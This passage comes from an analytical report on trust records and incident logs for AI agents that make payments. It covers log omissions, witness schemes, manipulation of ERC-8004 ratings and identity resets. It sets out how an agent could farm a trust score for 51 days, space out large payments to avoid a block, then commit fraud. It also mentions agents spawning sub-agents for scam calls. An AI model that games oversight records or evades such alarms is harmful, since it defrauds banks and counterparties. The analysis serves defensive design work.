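Never recorded             41          --          42    no gap
```

A supplier that removes the overspend before assigning it a number leaves no gap in the numbering. Emirdag suggests keeping the signing key in separate, protected hardware in case an attacker takes over the software that captures the agent's actions, but the hardware can sign only what it receives. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, a rival draft from June, states that its receipts don't prove that the recorded inputs are true or complete, or that the agent did nothing outside the monitored system.

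Receipts signed by both sides help reveal missing records. If the wholesaler accepts an order only when it comes with a record number, and signs that record too, it can later check whether the record is in the log. The supplier can then hide the order only if the wholesaler cooperates, perhaps in return for a quick refund. TrustChain's paired blocks have the same effect. But some violations involve no second party who could sign a record. If the agent copies a customer list to the wrong folder inside the supplier's own systems, only the supplier's logs could reveal it.

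Another option is to make a record before the agent acts. The July draft *Pre-Exec AI Auth SCITT Profile* (2026) defines signed permits, paired with records that close them. If the wholesaler refuses orders without a permit, an unclosed permit would show that an outcome is missing. An agent that can act without a permit can skip this step.

Logs can also leave out failed attempts. Nguyen and Husain have each organisation log the actions it allowed. If the wholesaler's software had blocked the $35,000 order, that log would not include it, although the bank might want to know about an agent that keeps trying to overspend.

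None of these measures helps if nobody recognises the violation. The wholesaler might log the order correctly but never compare it with the contract. Software can do that comparison for spending limits and deadlines, and auditors can check a sample of the rest. An act that no system logged and no victim noticed will stay undetected whatever signatures the record uses.

### Entries cut off the end or shown to only some readers

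Suppose the log holds 50 records about agent 7f3a and the complaint is number 49. A keeper that hands over only the first 48 gives the bank a chain with no gaps and no broken hashes. A hash chain protects the middle of a history much better than its end, because a missing record breaks the chain only if a later record is still there.

If the bank saved a receipt for record 50 on an earlier visit, it will notice. A new reader needs other evidence, such as a recent signed statement from the keeper that the latest record is number 50. The keeper could lie and sign a statement that the latest is number 48, but the wholesaler holds the keeper's own receipt for record 49 and could use it to prove the lie if it ever saw the statement. Toraman uses signed checkpoints for a similar purpose.

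A keeper might also show the complaint to one bank and hide it from another. Emirdag claims that SCITT guarantees against this through non-equivocation, which means that everyone sees the same sequence of records. But the draft also assumes that the keeper is honest and independent of the operator. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the keeper is dishonest or tied to the operator, which is when the bank most needs it.

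The hash chain limits what a dishonest custodian can do alone. The supplier's signature on record 43 covers the hash of record 42, so the custodian can't drop record 42 and keep record 43 without breaking the chain; it can only cut records from the end. It also can't show two banks different but complete histories unless the supplier signs both versions. Emirdag concedes that if the operator and custodian collude, they can invent, change or suppress evidence, and readers who rely only on that custodian's receipts won't find out.

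Outside witnesses could make such collusion harder. A witness keeps the latest root or chain hash it has seen, and signs a new one only if the new history extends the old. The bank accepts a history only if enough witnesses have signed it. Suppose there are five witnesses and the bank requires three signatures. A single dishonest witness is then enough for a split:

| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
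| Two honest witnesses | Sign | – |
| Two other honest witnesses | – | Sign |
| One dishonest witness | Signs | Signs |
| Total signatures | 3 | 3 |

If the bank requires four signatures, the two histories need eight in total. Honest witnesses contribute one each and dishonest ones at most two, so at least three of the five must be dishonest. However, under this stricter rule the bank can't accept any new history if two witnesses are offline.

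Readers can also catch a split by comparing receipts instead of roots. Two receipts for record 49 with different hashes prove that the custodian signed conflicting histories. Banks that neither compare receipts nor use witnesses could remain deceived indefinitely. No number of witnesses can reveal a complaint that was missing from every version.

### What the bank learns from a clean record

A clean record is more reassuring to the bank the more likely an unsafe agent is to have a recorded violation by now. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 agents are unsafe, and that the 900 safe ones never break a rule or receive a false complaint.

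| | 20% of unsafe agents have a recorded violation | 90% of unsafe agents have a recorded violation |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe agents with a violation on record | 20 | 90 |
| Unsafe agents with a clean record | 80 | 10 |
| Safe agents with a clean record | 900 | 900 |
| Chance that an agent with a clean record is unsafe | 80/980 ≈ 8.2% | 10/910 ≈ 1.1% |

In general, if p is the share of agents that are unsafe and d is the share of those with a recorded violation, then:

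risk after a clean record = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Before the bank queries an agent's record, it faces a 10% risk that the agent is unsafe. A clean record lowers that risk only slightly in the first case, to 8.2%, but to 1.1% in the second. Suppose a payment ordered by an unsafe agent has a one in ten chance of costing the bank the full $40,000. The expected loss is then $400 before the query, and a clean record reduces it to about $327 in the first case and $44 in the second. The query saves the bank money only when it turns up a violation and the bank refuses the payment. That happens with 2% of agents in the first case and 9% in the second. Each refusal avoids an expected loss of $4,000, so a query is worth $80 on average in the first case and $360 in the second.

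Several modest failures can combine to make d low. If 80% of unsafe agents have broken a rule by now, someone notices half of those violations, and half of the noticed violations reach the record, then d is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20% (counting one violation per agent). Better cryptography can protect the entries that reach the record, but it doesn't change the first two numbers.

The length of the history matters too. Suppose an unsafe agent breaks a rule once in 100 transactions and one violation in five reaches the record. Each transaction then has a 0.2% chance of producing an entry:

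| Clean transactions | Chance that an unsafe agent would have an entry by now | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 100 | 18% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 1.5% |

The bank therefore needs to know both how many transactions the agent has made and how many complaints it has received. The table assumes each violation has an independent chance of reaching the record. If the supplier's customers have all agreed to keep quiet, the agent will look just as clean after 1,000 transactions as after ten.

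A complaint can be informative even when a clean record isn't, but it is less informative when false complaints are common. For example, if 100 of 1,000 agents are unsafe and 20% of the unsafe agents have a complaint on record, a false complaint against 1% of the safe agents would bring the total to 29 agents with complaints, 69% of them unsafe. If 10% of the safe agents had a false complaint, perhaps because rivals pay for them, the total would be 110, and only 18% would be unsafe.

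A record keeper should at least distinguish between finding no violations and being unable to check. *Composite Trust Query Response Format for Agentic-Payment Audit Chains* (Hopley, 2026) limits a verifier to four answers: trusted, provisional, insufficient evidence and untrusted. The bank should find out more if the answer is "insufficient evidence" and stop if it is "untrusted". This helps when the audit chain has a visible gap, but a verifier could still answer "trusted" if the chain has no gaps and most of the agent's violations were never recorded in it.

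### How to measure what is missing

The testing incidents give only a hint of how often victims notice violations. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed the break-in, but even if victims normally noticed half of such break-ins, two victims would both miss theirs a quarter of the time. Overspends may also be easier to notice than break-ins because they leave an invoice.

A simple check would start with violations already confirmed, for example in insurance claims, card disputes or arbitration. If researchers looked up 200 of these and found 60 on the agents' records, the records would include 30% of them. The share for all violations would probably be lower, since this check counts only those that somebody noticed and pursued.

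Comparing two independent lists of violations can give an estimate of how many nobody recorded. Suppose merchants report 50 violations by a group of agents, auditors find 40 in the same period, and 10 appear on both lists. The auditors found 10 of the merchants' 50, or a fifth. If they also found about a fifth of all violations, the total is about 200. The two lists together contain 80, so about 120 are missing from both. The true number would be higher if merchants and auditors tend to notice the same obvious cases.

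The most direct test would be to plant violations. A regulator or trade association could have test agents exceed their spending limits at merchants that had agreed to take part but didn't know when the test would happen. If the agents overspent 100 times, the organisers could count how many entries appeared and how long each took. The delay matters as much as the count, because an entry that arrives four months later would be too late for a bank that has to decide on the $40,000 today.

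## How easily a good or bad record can be manufactured

Planted overspends would show how many true entries are missing from a record, but not how many of its entries are fake. A supplier can buy praise for its agent, and a rival can file complaints about an agent it has never dealt with. Whether they do depends on how much a fake entry costs and how much it changes a bank's decision.

The best evidence comes from ERC-8004, the open ledger, because anyone can download its feedback and count it. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and every rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from the launch in January to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback records:

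| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback with no evidence of a dealing | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
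| Rated agents with no other feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

They then asked whether an agent's average rating could serve as a trust signal. The registry met none of the four conditions they set: ratings must be comparable, nobody must be able to move the average at will with a few hostile entries, each entry must reflect a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than it earns.

### Numbers that don't belong in one average

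Reviewers choose their own tags and scales. On Base, 730 of the 764 entries above 100 reported revenue, and averaging revenue figures with quality ratings produces a meaningless score.

Comparing only scores that share a tag doesn't always help. Ethereum reviewers used the tag "review" for scores out of 5 and for scores out of 100, so a 4 could be good or terrible. The standard presents "reachable" as a yes-or-no value, but some reviewers gave it scores as high as 65.

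### How one entry can move an average anywhere

Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and an attacker wants to move the average to t by adding one entry, v. The existing ratings add up to nm, so the new average is (nm + v)/(n + 1). Setting this equal to t and solving for v gives:

v = (n + 1)t − nm

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. An attacker could bring that average to zero with a single rating of −1,552 × 99.9, or about −155,000. The contract accepts values as low as −10^38, so a long history of good ratings offers no protection against this attack.

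A reader can refuse such extreme values, as QuickNode's explorer does. The attacker then needs several entries. If c is the highest allowed value, raising the average from m to t takes

k = n(t − m)/(c − t)

entries at the maximum, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs 4 × 10/10 = 4 entries of 100 to reach 90, which would cost about a cent on Base. Most real agents are easier to promote than this. Among ratings that appeared to use a 0–100 scale, the median agent on each network needed only one more perfect rating to reach 90.

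A median, the middle value when the ratings are in order, resists extreme entries much better than a mean. If the four existing ratings are 76, 79, 81 and 84, adding an entry of −155,000 lowers the mean from 80 to about −31,000 but the median only from 80 to 79. To control the median, an attacker needs about as many entries as everyone else combined.

That is a weak defence when entries are cheap. Four fake ratings of 100 would raise this agent's median to 92, slightly more than its mean. Even for the agent with 1,552 ratings, 1,553 zeros would bring the median to zero at a cost of about $4.20 on Base. (With capped values, 171 zeros would be enough to push its mean below 90, for 46 cents.)

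A median also hides true complaints. If the procurement agent had 1,000 ratings of 100 and the wholesaler's entry of −15,000, its mean would be about 85 and its median 100. The median treats a rare, serious violation the same way as an attack, because both are outliers. A bank that wants to know about violations should read the reports of them separately from any score.

### Ratings with no dealing behind them

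A reviewer can attach proof of payment or a reference to a task, but almost nobody does. Many agents take payment through x402, a protocol for paying small sums over the web, usually in the digital dollar USDC. Xiong and colleagues looked for payments that reviewers hadn't mentioned and found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent a USDC transfer of the type x402 uses.

Some of the other 93.8% may have rated real dealings, because they could have paid by card or used a free service. The test also looks only for reviewers who paid, so the wholesaler would fail it, because the procurement agent was the one paying. But other evidence also suggests that many ratings weren't based on real dealings. On Base, 41% of rated agents had no link to a registration file, so customers couldn't find an address for them in the registry.

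In the median case, manipulating a score costs only the network fee for one entry. Xiong and colleagues compared this cost with the payments they could trace to individual agents on Base. The median paid agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of moving a score. An agent's total income isn't the same as an attacker's profit, though, and the study doesn't establish whether manipulated scores have cost anyone money. With typical sums this small, there may have been little to steal. There would be more to steal if, for example, a bank released $40,000 because of such a score.

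### Finding fake reviewers by who funded them

A new wallet normally needs a little of the network's own currency to pay fees. Xiong and colleagues traced who first sent currency to each reviewer's wallet, who first funded that sender, and so on back to the source. They treated reviewers with the same source as a possible coordinated group, even across different networks.

```
source wallet --> wallet A --> reviewer 1
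              --> wallet B --> reviewer 2
              --> reviewer 3
```

Here all three reviewers belong to one group, although only reviewer 3 received money directly from the source.

The test could flag honest people because customers of a cryptocurrency exchange often receive their first funds from the same exchange wallet, so a hundred strangers could look like one campaign. The researchers excluded smart contracts as funding sources but describe no similar exclusion for exchanges. If exchanges were exempt, an attacker could evade the test by funding each fake reviewer with a separate withdrawal.

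The payment data also cast doubt on the feedback. On Base, 669 feedback records cited an x402 payment, and Xiong and colleagues traced 668 of those payments to one escrow service. The payments were real, but the funding test flagged about 93% of all Base records that claimed a payment. The reviewers may have been colluding with the agents they paid, or they may have been ordinary customers whose wallets had a common funder, such as a platform that helps new users get started.

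Some groups of wallets are much harder to explain innocently. One operator on Base funded 80 wallets through a contract. Each gave a perfect 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them never made another transaction. The headline figures exclude contract funding, so they can miss campaigns like this one. On BSC, 20 wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, including 6,295 in a single day.

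Coordinated ratings also don't always promote an agent. Where agents had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BSC. The large BSC group gave a 70 in 73% of its entries, which looks more like an automated template than an attack on particular agents. The percentages are therefore best read as the share of reviewers who may not be independent, which is reason enough for the bank not to count their ratings as separate evidence.

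### The designers' reply and six proposed repairs

An early post in the *ERC-8004* forum thread explained that readers would filter or weight feedback by the reviewer's own reputation, and that nobody would base a decision on a single entry. ERC-8004's designers never presented the raw average as a trust signal. If the bank in the earlier example counts only feedback from the wholesaler and the shipping company, feedback from unknown wallets can't affect its assessment, however many there are.

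Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this but answer that the expected systems for judging reviewers had not yet appeared, and that outside scorers still had to work with the same doubtful entries. Both sides can be right. The registry works as a public notice board, but in May a stranger without a list of trusted reviewers couldn't learn much from it.

The researchers shared their findings with the standard's proposers and made six recommendations. Some would create difficulties for the wholesaler:

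| Recommendation | Effect on the wholesaler's complaint |
|---|---|
| Define one test of whether an agent is live, and hide inactive ones with their reputations | The supplier could hide the complaint by taking the agent's file offline, but the agent would then look inactive |
| Give each tag a fixed unit, range and direction | The bank could find the complaint easily if there were a tag for broken limits |
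| Use a median or trimmed mean, cap values and limit each reviewer's influence | The complaint would barely affect the score |
| Require evidence of a real dealing | The rule would have to accept payments from the agent as well as payments to it |
| Make influence cost more when more is at stake | The wholesaler might have to risk a deposit to report the truth |
| Group reviewers by funding source or verified identity, and cap each group | The complaint could share its weight with strangers who used the same exchange |

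Requiring payments wouldn't stop a supplier from paying its own agent from a second wallet, because the money comes straight back. The supplier would lose only the fees and any marketplace commission. Adding the funding test would help, since the supplier would also have to hide where the second wallet got its money.

### Other measurements from 2026

Two other studies of Ethereum also found very few reviewers. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) examined the first 10,000 agents, using data up to 9 April. Only 628 had any feedback, and one reviewer had written 645 of the 980 entries. Only 18 agents had feedback from more than one reviewer, so for nearly all the agents with feedback, an "average" was one reviewer's opinion.

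In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David counted about 34,000 agents on Ethereum by 9 June. About 95% had no reviewer, and 35 had more than four. OB-David suspects that much activity goes unrecorded because Ethereum's fees are high. Base has far more ratings, which fits that explanation, but most of them came from flagged reviewers.

The vendor RNWY describes an agent with more than 1,500 perfect ratings, all from wallets with no earlier transactions. This could be the agent with 1,552 ratings in Xiong and colleagues' data, which was the best-reviewed agent on the three networks.

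These studies overlap, so they aren't three independent confirmations. The system has also grown since. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin and Chen, 2026) analysed 386,665 registered identities, and *AgentValve* reports more than 550,000 by October. Reviewers may also have become more varied, but identity counts don't measure that.

### Building a good score for one large fraud

A trust authority can ignore strangers' ratings and score only the payments it observes. An attacker must then behave well for a while, which takes longer than creating wallets but can pay much more.

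Sharif's draft makes agents wait 7 days at spending level 1, 14 at level 2 and 30 at level 3 before they can rise to the next level. An attacker could reach the top level in 51 days, although the draft's estimate is more than 60.

| Level | Earliest day | Most the agent can spend in a day | Daily limit per day waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $50 | – |
| 2 | 7 | $500 | $71 |
| 3 | 21 | $5,000 | $238 |
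| 4 | 51 | $200,000 | $3,922 |

Waiting the last 30 days multiplies the possible haul by 40, so a patient attacker has every reason to continue.

The score itself is easy to manufacture. An agent that runs the code it declared and makes small, regular payments could reach a raw score of 80 without any points for tenure. Each clean payment earns half a point, whether it is for $5 or $500, so 60 of them would earn the maximum bonus of 30. At $5 each, those payments would cost $300, less whatever the purchases are worth to the attacker.

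Suppose the bank lends money to level 4 agents for short periods. On day 51, the attacker's agent uses the bank's money to pay $50,000 to each of four accomplices, then disappears. The draft has two relevant alarms:

- Each payment would count as an anomaly for its size and cost 5 points, but the draft doesn't require the authority to block it.
- Three payments above 85% of the limit within an hour trigger an immediate block, so the attacker leaves 40 minutes between payments.

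If the dimensions stayed fixed, four anomalies would leave the score at 90. In practice the dimensions would fall, and the authority might stop the agent after one or two payments. The attacker would still have $50,000 or $100,000 after spending $300.

Sharif acknowledges the risk of patient attackers but suggests that 60 days of legitimate operation may cost more than the fraud would bring in. For that to be true of a $200,000 fraud after 51 days, the agent would have to cost about $3,900 a day to run, or $980 a day if the fraud were a single $50,000 payment. An agent that makes one or two small purchases a day costs far less.

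The draft also requires extra auditing at level 4, which could catch the fraud if someone reviewed the first large payment before releasing it. Its cap on each developer's total spending stops one account from running a hundred such agents. But the draft has no procedure for checking developers' identities, so an attacker might open several accounts.

Farming would be more expensive if the spending limit depended on the value of past payments. If an agent could spend at most twice the value of its past undisputed payments, the attacker would need $25,000 of them before a $50,000 fraud. Some of those payments could still be between the attacker's own firms. Sharif gives no credit for payments within one developer's account, but the authority would have to recognise when two accounts belong to the same person.

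According to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*, an AI agent called Kai Gritun proposed 103 code changes to 95 open-source projects within two weeks of joining GitHub in February 2026. Maintainers accepted several, and the agent cited them when it emailed other maintainers to ask for paid work. This may have been ordinary self-promotion, since trust records are supposed to encourage agents to earn a reputation through useful work. Digital Bytes' *AI agents now have on-chain credit scores* warns that someone could build a score in a similar way and sell the identity to a criminal.

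### Taking only easy tasks

An operator can also improve an agent's record honestly by choosing what it does. In this example, agent B is worse than agent A at both kinds of job:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy jobs | 99% | 97% |
| Success on hard jobs | 80% | 60% |
| Jobs taken | 500 easy, 500 hard | 1,000 easy |
| Overall success rate | 89.5% | 97% |

Agent B has the better record because it never takes a hard job. No entry is false, so neither signatures nor proof of payment would help.

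The same applies to spending limits. An agent that has bought only $50 boxes of paper has had no chance to break a $20,000 limit. Before releasing $40,000, the bank should ask how the agent behaved on payments of a similar size. The overall totals in Sharif's public reply couldn't show that. Grouping payments by size in the record would solve most of this problem, but it would also reveal more about the supplier's business.

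### False accusations by rivals

A rival might gain more from damaging the procurement agent's record than from improving its own. Filing a false complaint on Base costs a fraction of a cent. The complaint would have little effect on a bank that ignores unknown reviewers, but many other readers may not ignore them.

The rival has an even cheaper option under Sharif's draft, because the 10-point penalty for a failed identity challenge falls on the agent and not on the impostor. The rival needs only to pose as agent 7f3a and return a bad signature. Starting from a raw score of 70 and a bonus of 15:

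| Failed attempts by the rival | Agent's score | Limit per transaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | $50,000 |
| 1 | 75 | $1,000 |
| 5 | 40 | $100 |

The fifth attempt lowers the bonus to its minimum of −30. The agent would then need 80 clean transactions and at least 44 days to return to level 4, even if its other measures stayed the same. Sharif's threat analysis states that outsiders can't trigger anomalies without the agent's credentials, but under this rule an impostor's attempt also adds to the agent's anomaly count. The obvious fix is to reject the impostor, alert the operator and leave the score unchanged.

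A rival can't forge a supplier's signature, so it is harder for the rival to invent violations if complaints must include documents the supplier signed. A real customer is more dangerous because it has genuine documents and can lie about what happened afterwards. For example, it could threaten to falsely report a late delivery unless it gets a refund.

A deposit would discourage such threats, but also honest reports. Suppose a false complaint is worth $4,500 to a rival and an arbitrator catches 90% of false complaints. The rival expects to lose money only if the deposit exceeds $5,000. If the arbitrator also wrongly rejects 10% of true complaints, an honest wholesaler that puts down $5,000 loses $500 on average and gains little, since the warning mostly benefits others. Refunding deposits for complaints with signed evidence would reduce this loss, and so would keeping a deposit only when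 an arbitrator finds that the complaint was a deliberate lie.

### A test that could settle the matter

Existing measurements show that the first version of an open ledger is easy to manipulate, but they don't show whether a repaired version would be. AgentValve's caps worked in simulation, but the researchers chose the attackers themselves, and the caps also blocked many honest payments.

A better test would pit a repaired design against people who profit from breaking it. The organisers could run 300 agents at real merchants for six months, long enough for an attacker to outlast a 51-day wait. They would build some agents to break spending limits and keep a private list of which ones. Several attacking teams would know all the rules and receive a fixed budget for promoting bad agents and discrediting good ones. The teams could keep whatever they took from a prize fund.

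The organisers would then compare the cost of the cheapest successful attack with what it earned. They would also count how many true complaints reached the bank and how many honest new agents the bank turned away, because a system can block every fake by ignoring almost everyone. They should run the same attacks against a bank that picked twenty reviewers by hand. If the repaired design helped the bank catch no more bad agents than the hand-picked reviewers did, or let any team make a profit, the bank would do better to keep its own list.

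## What the record follows when an agent changes

Even a true complaint from a firm the bank trusts may be out of date, because the supplier may since have restarted the agent, given it a new key, rewritten its prompt or moved it to another model. What the wholesaler named in its entry determines whether the bank finds the complaint and how much weight the bank should give it.

### From one session to every copy of a model

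Chan and colleagues list several levels at which an ID could report incidents. The narrowest is the instance, roughly one chat session with one user. Wider levels group incidents by a property the instances share (such as a harmful instruction in the system prompt), by user, by version of a system, or across all its versions.

Suppose the supplier runs six agents, and 10,000 agents at other firms use the same model version as the procurement agent. The table shows what happens if the entry names only one thing. It includes the key because signed records rely on keys.

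| The entry names | Who gets the warning | Who escapes, or takes unfair blame |
|---|---|---|
| The session | Firms still dealing with that session | The supplier escapes by opening a new session |
| The key | Anyone dealing with an agent that uses the key | The supplier escapes by changing the key, while a repaired agent with the old key still takes the blame |
| The configuration | Anyone dealing with an agent that has the same model, tools and prompt | The supplier escapes by changing one word of the prompt |
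| The model version | Anyone dealing with any agent that uses it | 10,000 agents at unrelated firms may take unfair blame |
| The operator | Anyone dealing with any of the supplier's six agents | The other five agents may take unfair blame |

The right level depends on why the agent overspent. If the supplier typed the wrong limit into the prompt, the fault lies in the configuration, and perhaps in how carefully the supplier works. If the model tends to lose track of limits in long negotiations, the other 10,000 agents may do the same, and their counterparties would want to know. If a thief used a stolen key, the bank should distrust the key and nothing else. The wholesaler sees only an order for $35,000, so it can't tell which of these happened.

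The entry should therefore name as many levels as possible and let the reader choose among them. Aircraft tail numbers, on which Chan and colleagues modelled their IDs, work this way, because each can lead to maintenance records for the plane's separate systems. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) similarly argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, service address, model or software version, authority over a wallet, permitted tasks and past behaviour. The wholesaler can read the key from the order and perhaps the operator from a certificate, but it has to rely on the supplier's word or a configuration attestation for the model and the prompt.

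### One model behind thousands of agents

A record that counts violations by model version would make popular models look dangerous. Here is an invented comparison:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents using it | 10,000 | 100 |
| Purchases per agent per day | 50 | 50 |
| Violations | 1 in 100,000 purchases | 1 in 10,000 purchases |
| Violations per year | 1,825 | About 183 |

Model A has ten times as many violations on record, although it has only a tenth as many per purchase. To correct for this, the record keeper would need to know how many purchases each model made, but those purchases are spread across thousands of firms. A model's developer may see every request without knowing which ones ended in a purchase.

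Even an accurate rate for a model is weak evidence about one agent, because two firms can use the same model with very different software around it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an agent as a model together with a harness, the software that turns the model's outputs into actions, and a scaffold, which supplies tools and memory. A harness that compared every order with the contract limit would have stopped the overspend whatever the model did. The bank might use the model's rate for an agent with no history of its own, and rely on that rate less as the agent builds a history.

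### New keys, copies and sub-agents

Firms have good reasons to change keys, such as a suspected theft. ERC-8004 allows for this by separating the owner from the agent's signing wallet. The owner's address holds the agent's token and can authorise a new wallet (Quicknode, 2026). Feedback refers to the agent's number, so the complaint about agent 8150 remains on its record after the change.

Nguyen and Husain derive the identifier from the public key, so a new key produces a new identifier. The supplier could use the old key to sign a notice that names the new one, but a supplier hiding a complaint would omit the notice. A thief who stole the old key could also sign such a notice. Confirming the change with a separate owner's key, which the supplier keeps offline, would be safer.

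Suppose the supplier copies the procurement agent 19 times on 25 November, and one of the 20 overspends the next day. The other 19 did nothing wrong, but they share its prompt and its history up to the split. When a conversation branches, Chan and colleagues would give each branch its own ID and a link to the common ancestor. The bank could then find the complaint about one agent without attributing it to another. Chan and colleagues would let a saved session keep its ID when a user reloads it, because its earlier incidents may still be relevant.

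Links matter even more for sub-agents, the helpers that an agent creates for part of a task. Without links, the supplier could have a new sub-agent place each risky order, then delete that sub-agent along with its complaints. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that creates sub-agents at several AI companies to make scam phone calls. Links from each sub-agent to its creator would lead investigators back to the person responsible.

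A determined user can break the chain by copying the text of an old session into a new one by hand. The company running the system could look for suspiciously similar inputs, but that means inspecting what its customers write. Chan and colleagues think this may be justified only when the stakes are high.

### When a reset pays

An operator with a bad record can also abandon the agent's identity and register a new one. This identity reset pays if:

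c + P < L

Here c is the cost of the new identity, P is the business lost while others distrust the newcomer, and L is the business that would have been lost by keeping the old record.

Suppose the procurement agent earns the supplier $300 a day by finding cheap parts. Because of the complaint, a third of sellers refuse to deal with it, which costs $100 a day. Sellers ignore complaints older than 180 days, so L is $18,000. A new identity takes $500 of staff time. Low spending limits then cost the supplier $200 a day during a 51-day probation, the minimum time an agent needs to reach the top level under Sharif's draft.

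| | c + P | L | Better choice for the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probation | $500 | $18,000 | Reset |
| 51 days of probation | $10,700 | $18,000 | Reset |
| 90 days of probation | $18,500 | $18,000 | Keep the old identity |
| 51 days, and complaints expire after 90 days | $10,700 | $9,000 | Keep the old identity |

The last row suggests that a more forgiving record can work better, because the supplier loses less by keeping its name. Longer probation also discourages resets, but it costs every honest newcomer in the same position $18,000.

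An operator can avoid most of this cost by registering a spare agent before anything goes wrong. The spare makes small purchases while the main agent does the work. If those purchases cost $300, a reset costs about $800 in total, and probation no longer deters the operator.

### Why honest newcomers bear the cost

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, studied whether a rule could discourage resets in online communities without punishing honest newcomers. They concluded that some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when new names are free.

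In their model, which Friedman and Resnick (1999) had earlier circulated as a draft, players meet in random pairs each round and either cooperate or cheat:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 1 | You get −1 |
| You cheat | You get 2 | You get 0 |

After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the history of every name. If names were permanent, the other players could punish each cheater in the next round, and nearly everyone would cooperate. But when new names are free, a cheater comes back as a newcomer.

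One solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating while established players cheat them with some probability q. How large q must be depends on how much more established players earn than newcomers. A newcomer meets an established player with probability 1 − α and gets 2 less when cheated. An established player meets a newcomer with probability α and gets 1 more by cheating. Established players therefore earn q(2 − α) more per round on average.

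A player who cheats another established player gains 1 now but loses that gap in the next round, if still in the game. In a large population where nobody makes mistakes, cheating doesn't pay if:

(1 − α)(2 − α)q ≥ 1

If a fraction α = 0.1 of the players leave each round, q must be at least 1/(0.9 × 1.9), or about 58%. Whenever an established player cheats a newcomer, the pair earns 1 in total instead of 2, so the average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95.

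Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. If everyone instead agreed to stop cooperating for good after a single act of cheating, newcomers would be spared as long as nobody cheated, but one mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

Dues can do more damage in practice than in the model, where the loss looks small because they last only one round. Friedman and Resnick describe an online support group for parents of premature babies, where one person's story turned out to be false after months of posts. The group then began checking that members were parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

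They also found that starting newcomers on small deals wastes more than making them pay something to established members. Sharif's spending levels start newcomers on small deals, and the larger purchases they prevent benefit nobody. An entry fee wastes less because someone receives the money, but a fee high enough to deter a rich firm may be more than a poor one can afford.

### Selling a good name

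A good record creates the opposite problem, because its owner can sell it. When someone buys an agent's token under *ERC-8004*, the feedback stays with the agent's number, so the buyer gets good reviews they didn't earn.

In the example above, an honest buyer would pay up to $10,200 for an established identity, the amount it saves by skipping probation. A fraudster who expects to steal $50,000 before anyone stops the agent can offer more. In *What's in a Name?*, Tadelis (1999) analysed a market in which customers can't see that a firm's name has changed hands. He found no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. In such an equilibrium, customers would trust every good name, so bad firms would want to buy them too.

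Names still have value when they can be traded, and the trade gives owners a reason to look after them. In a later model, from *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001), a name's price rises after a success and falls after a failure. An operator about to retire its agent and sell its name therefore has a reason to behave until the end, because a last-minute fraud would lower the sale price.

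*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) reports 1,961 transfers involving 1,816 of the first 10,000 ERC-8004 agents in roughly two weeks. Most probably weren't sales of reputations. About 83% took place within a day and a half of launch, when the agents had had little time to earn a reputation, and Xiong and colleagues found that some platforms register identities and distribute them to users.

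The blockchain shows these transfers, so the bank could ignore praise given before the latest transfer. Disclosing transfers might also improve the market. *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* (Deb, 2012) found that names can still be sold when customers see the change of owner, and that competent firms can then set themselves apart.

But control of an agent can change without a visible transfer of its token. Ethereum's *ERC-8217* lets a second token control an ERC-8004 agent. If someone sells the second token, control passes to the buyer while the ERC-8004 ownership record stays the same, so the bank would have to check both tokens. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes identities that nobody can transfer, but the supplier could still sell the agent's private key, or the whole company, without moving any token.

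When the bank does learn of a sale, it could keep the old complaints and reset the praise to zero. The supplier then couldn't erase the complaint by "selling" the agent to itself, and a fraudster would gain little by buying an agent with a good record. An honest company that bought the whole business would also lose the benefit of the agent's good record, although it could show the bank that the same staff still ran the agent.

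### Tying the record to a company

Companies are harder to replace than keys, so the record could follow the company. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a system of identifiers, called LEIs, that covers more than 3.4 million organisations. A digital version, the verifiable LEI, lets an organisation prove who may act for it. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes extending this to agents through signed mandates:

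```
supplier's LEI --> finance chief's role --> agent's mandate --> payment
```

The supplier's finance chief signs a mandate that states what the agent may do, how much it may spend, who it may deal with and when its authority ends. The bank checks every link, confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate, and compares the payment with the limits. The agent never needs the supplier's banking password.

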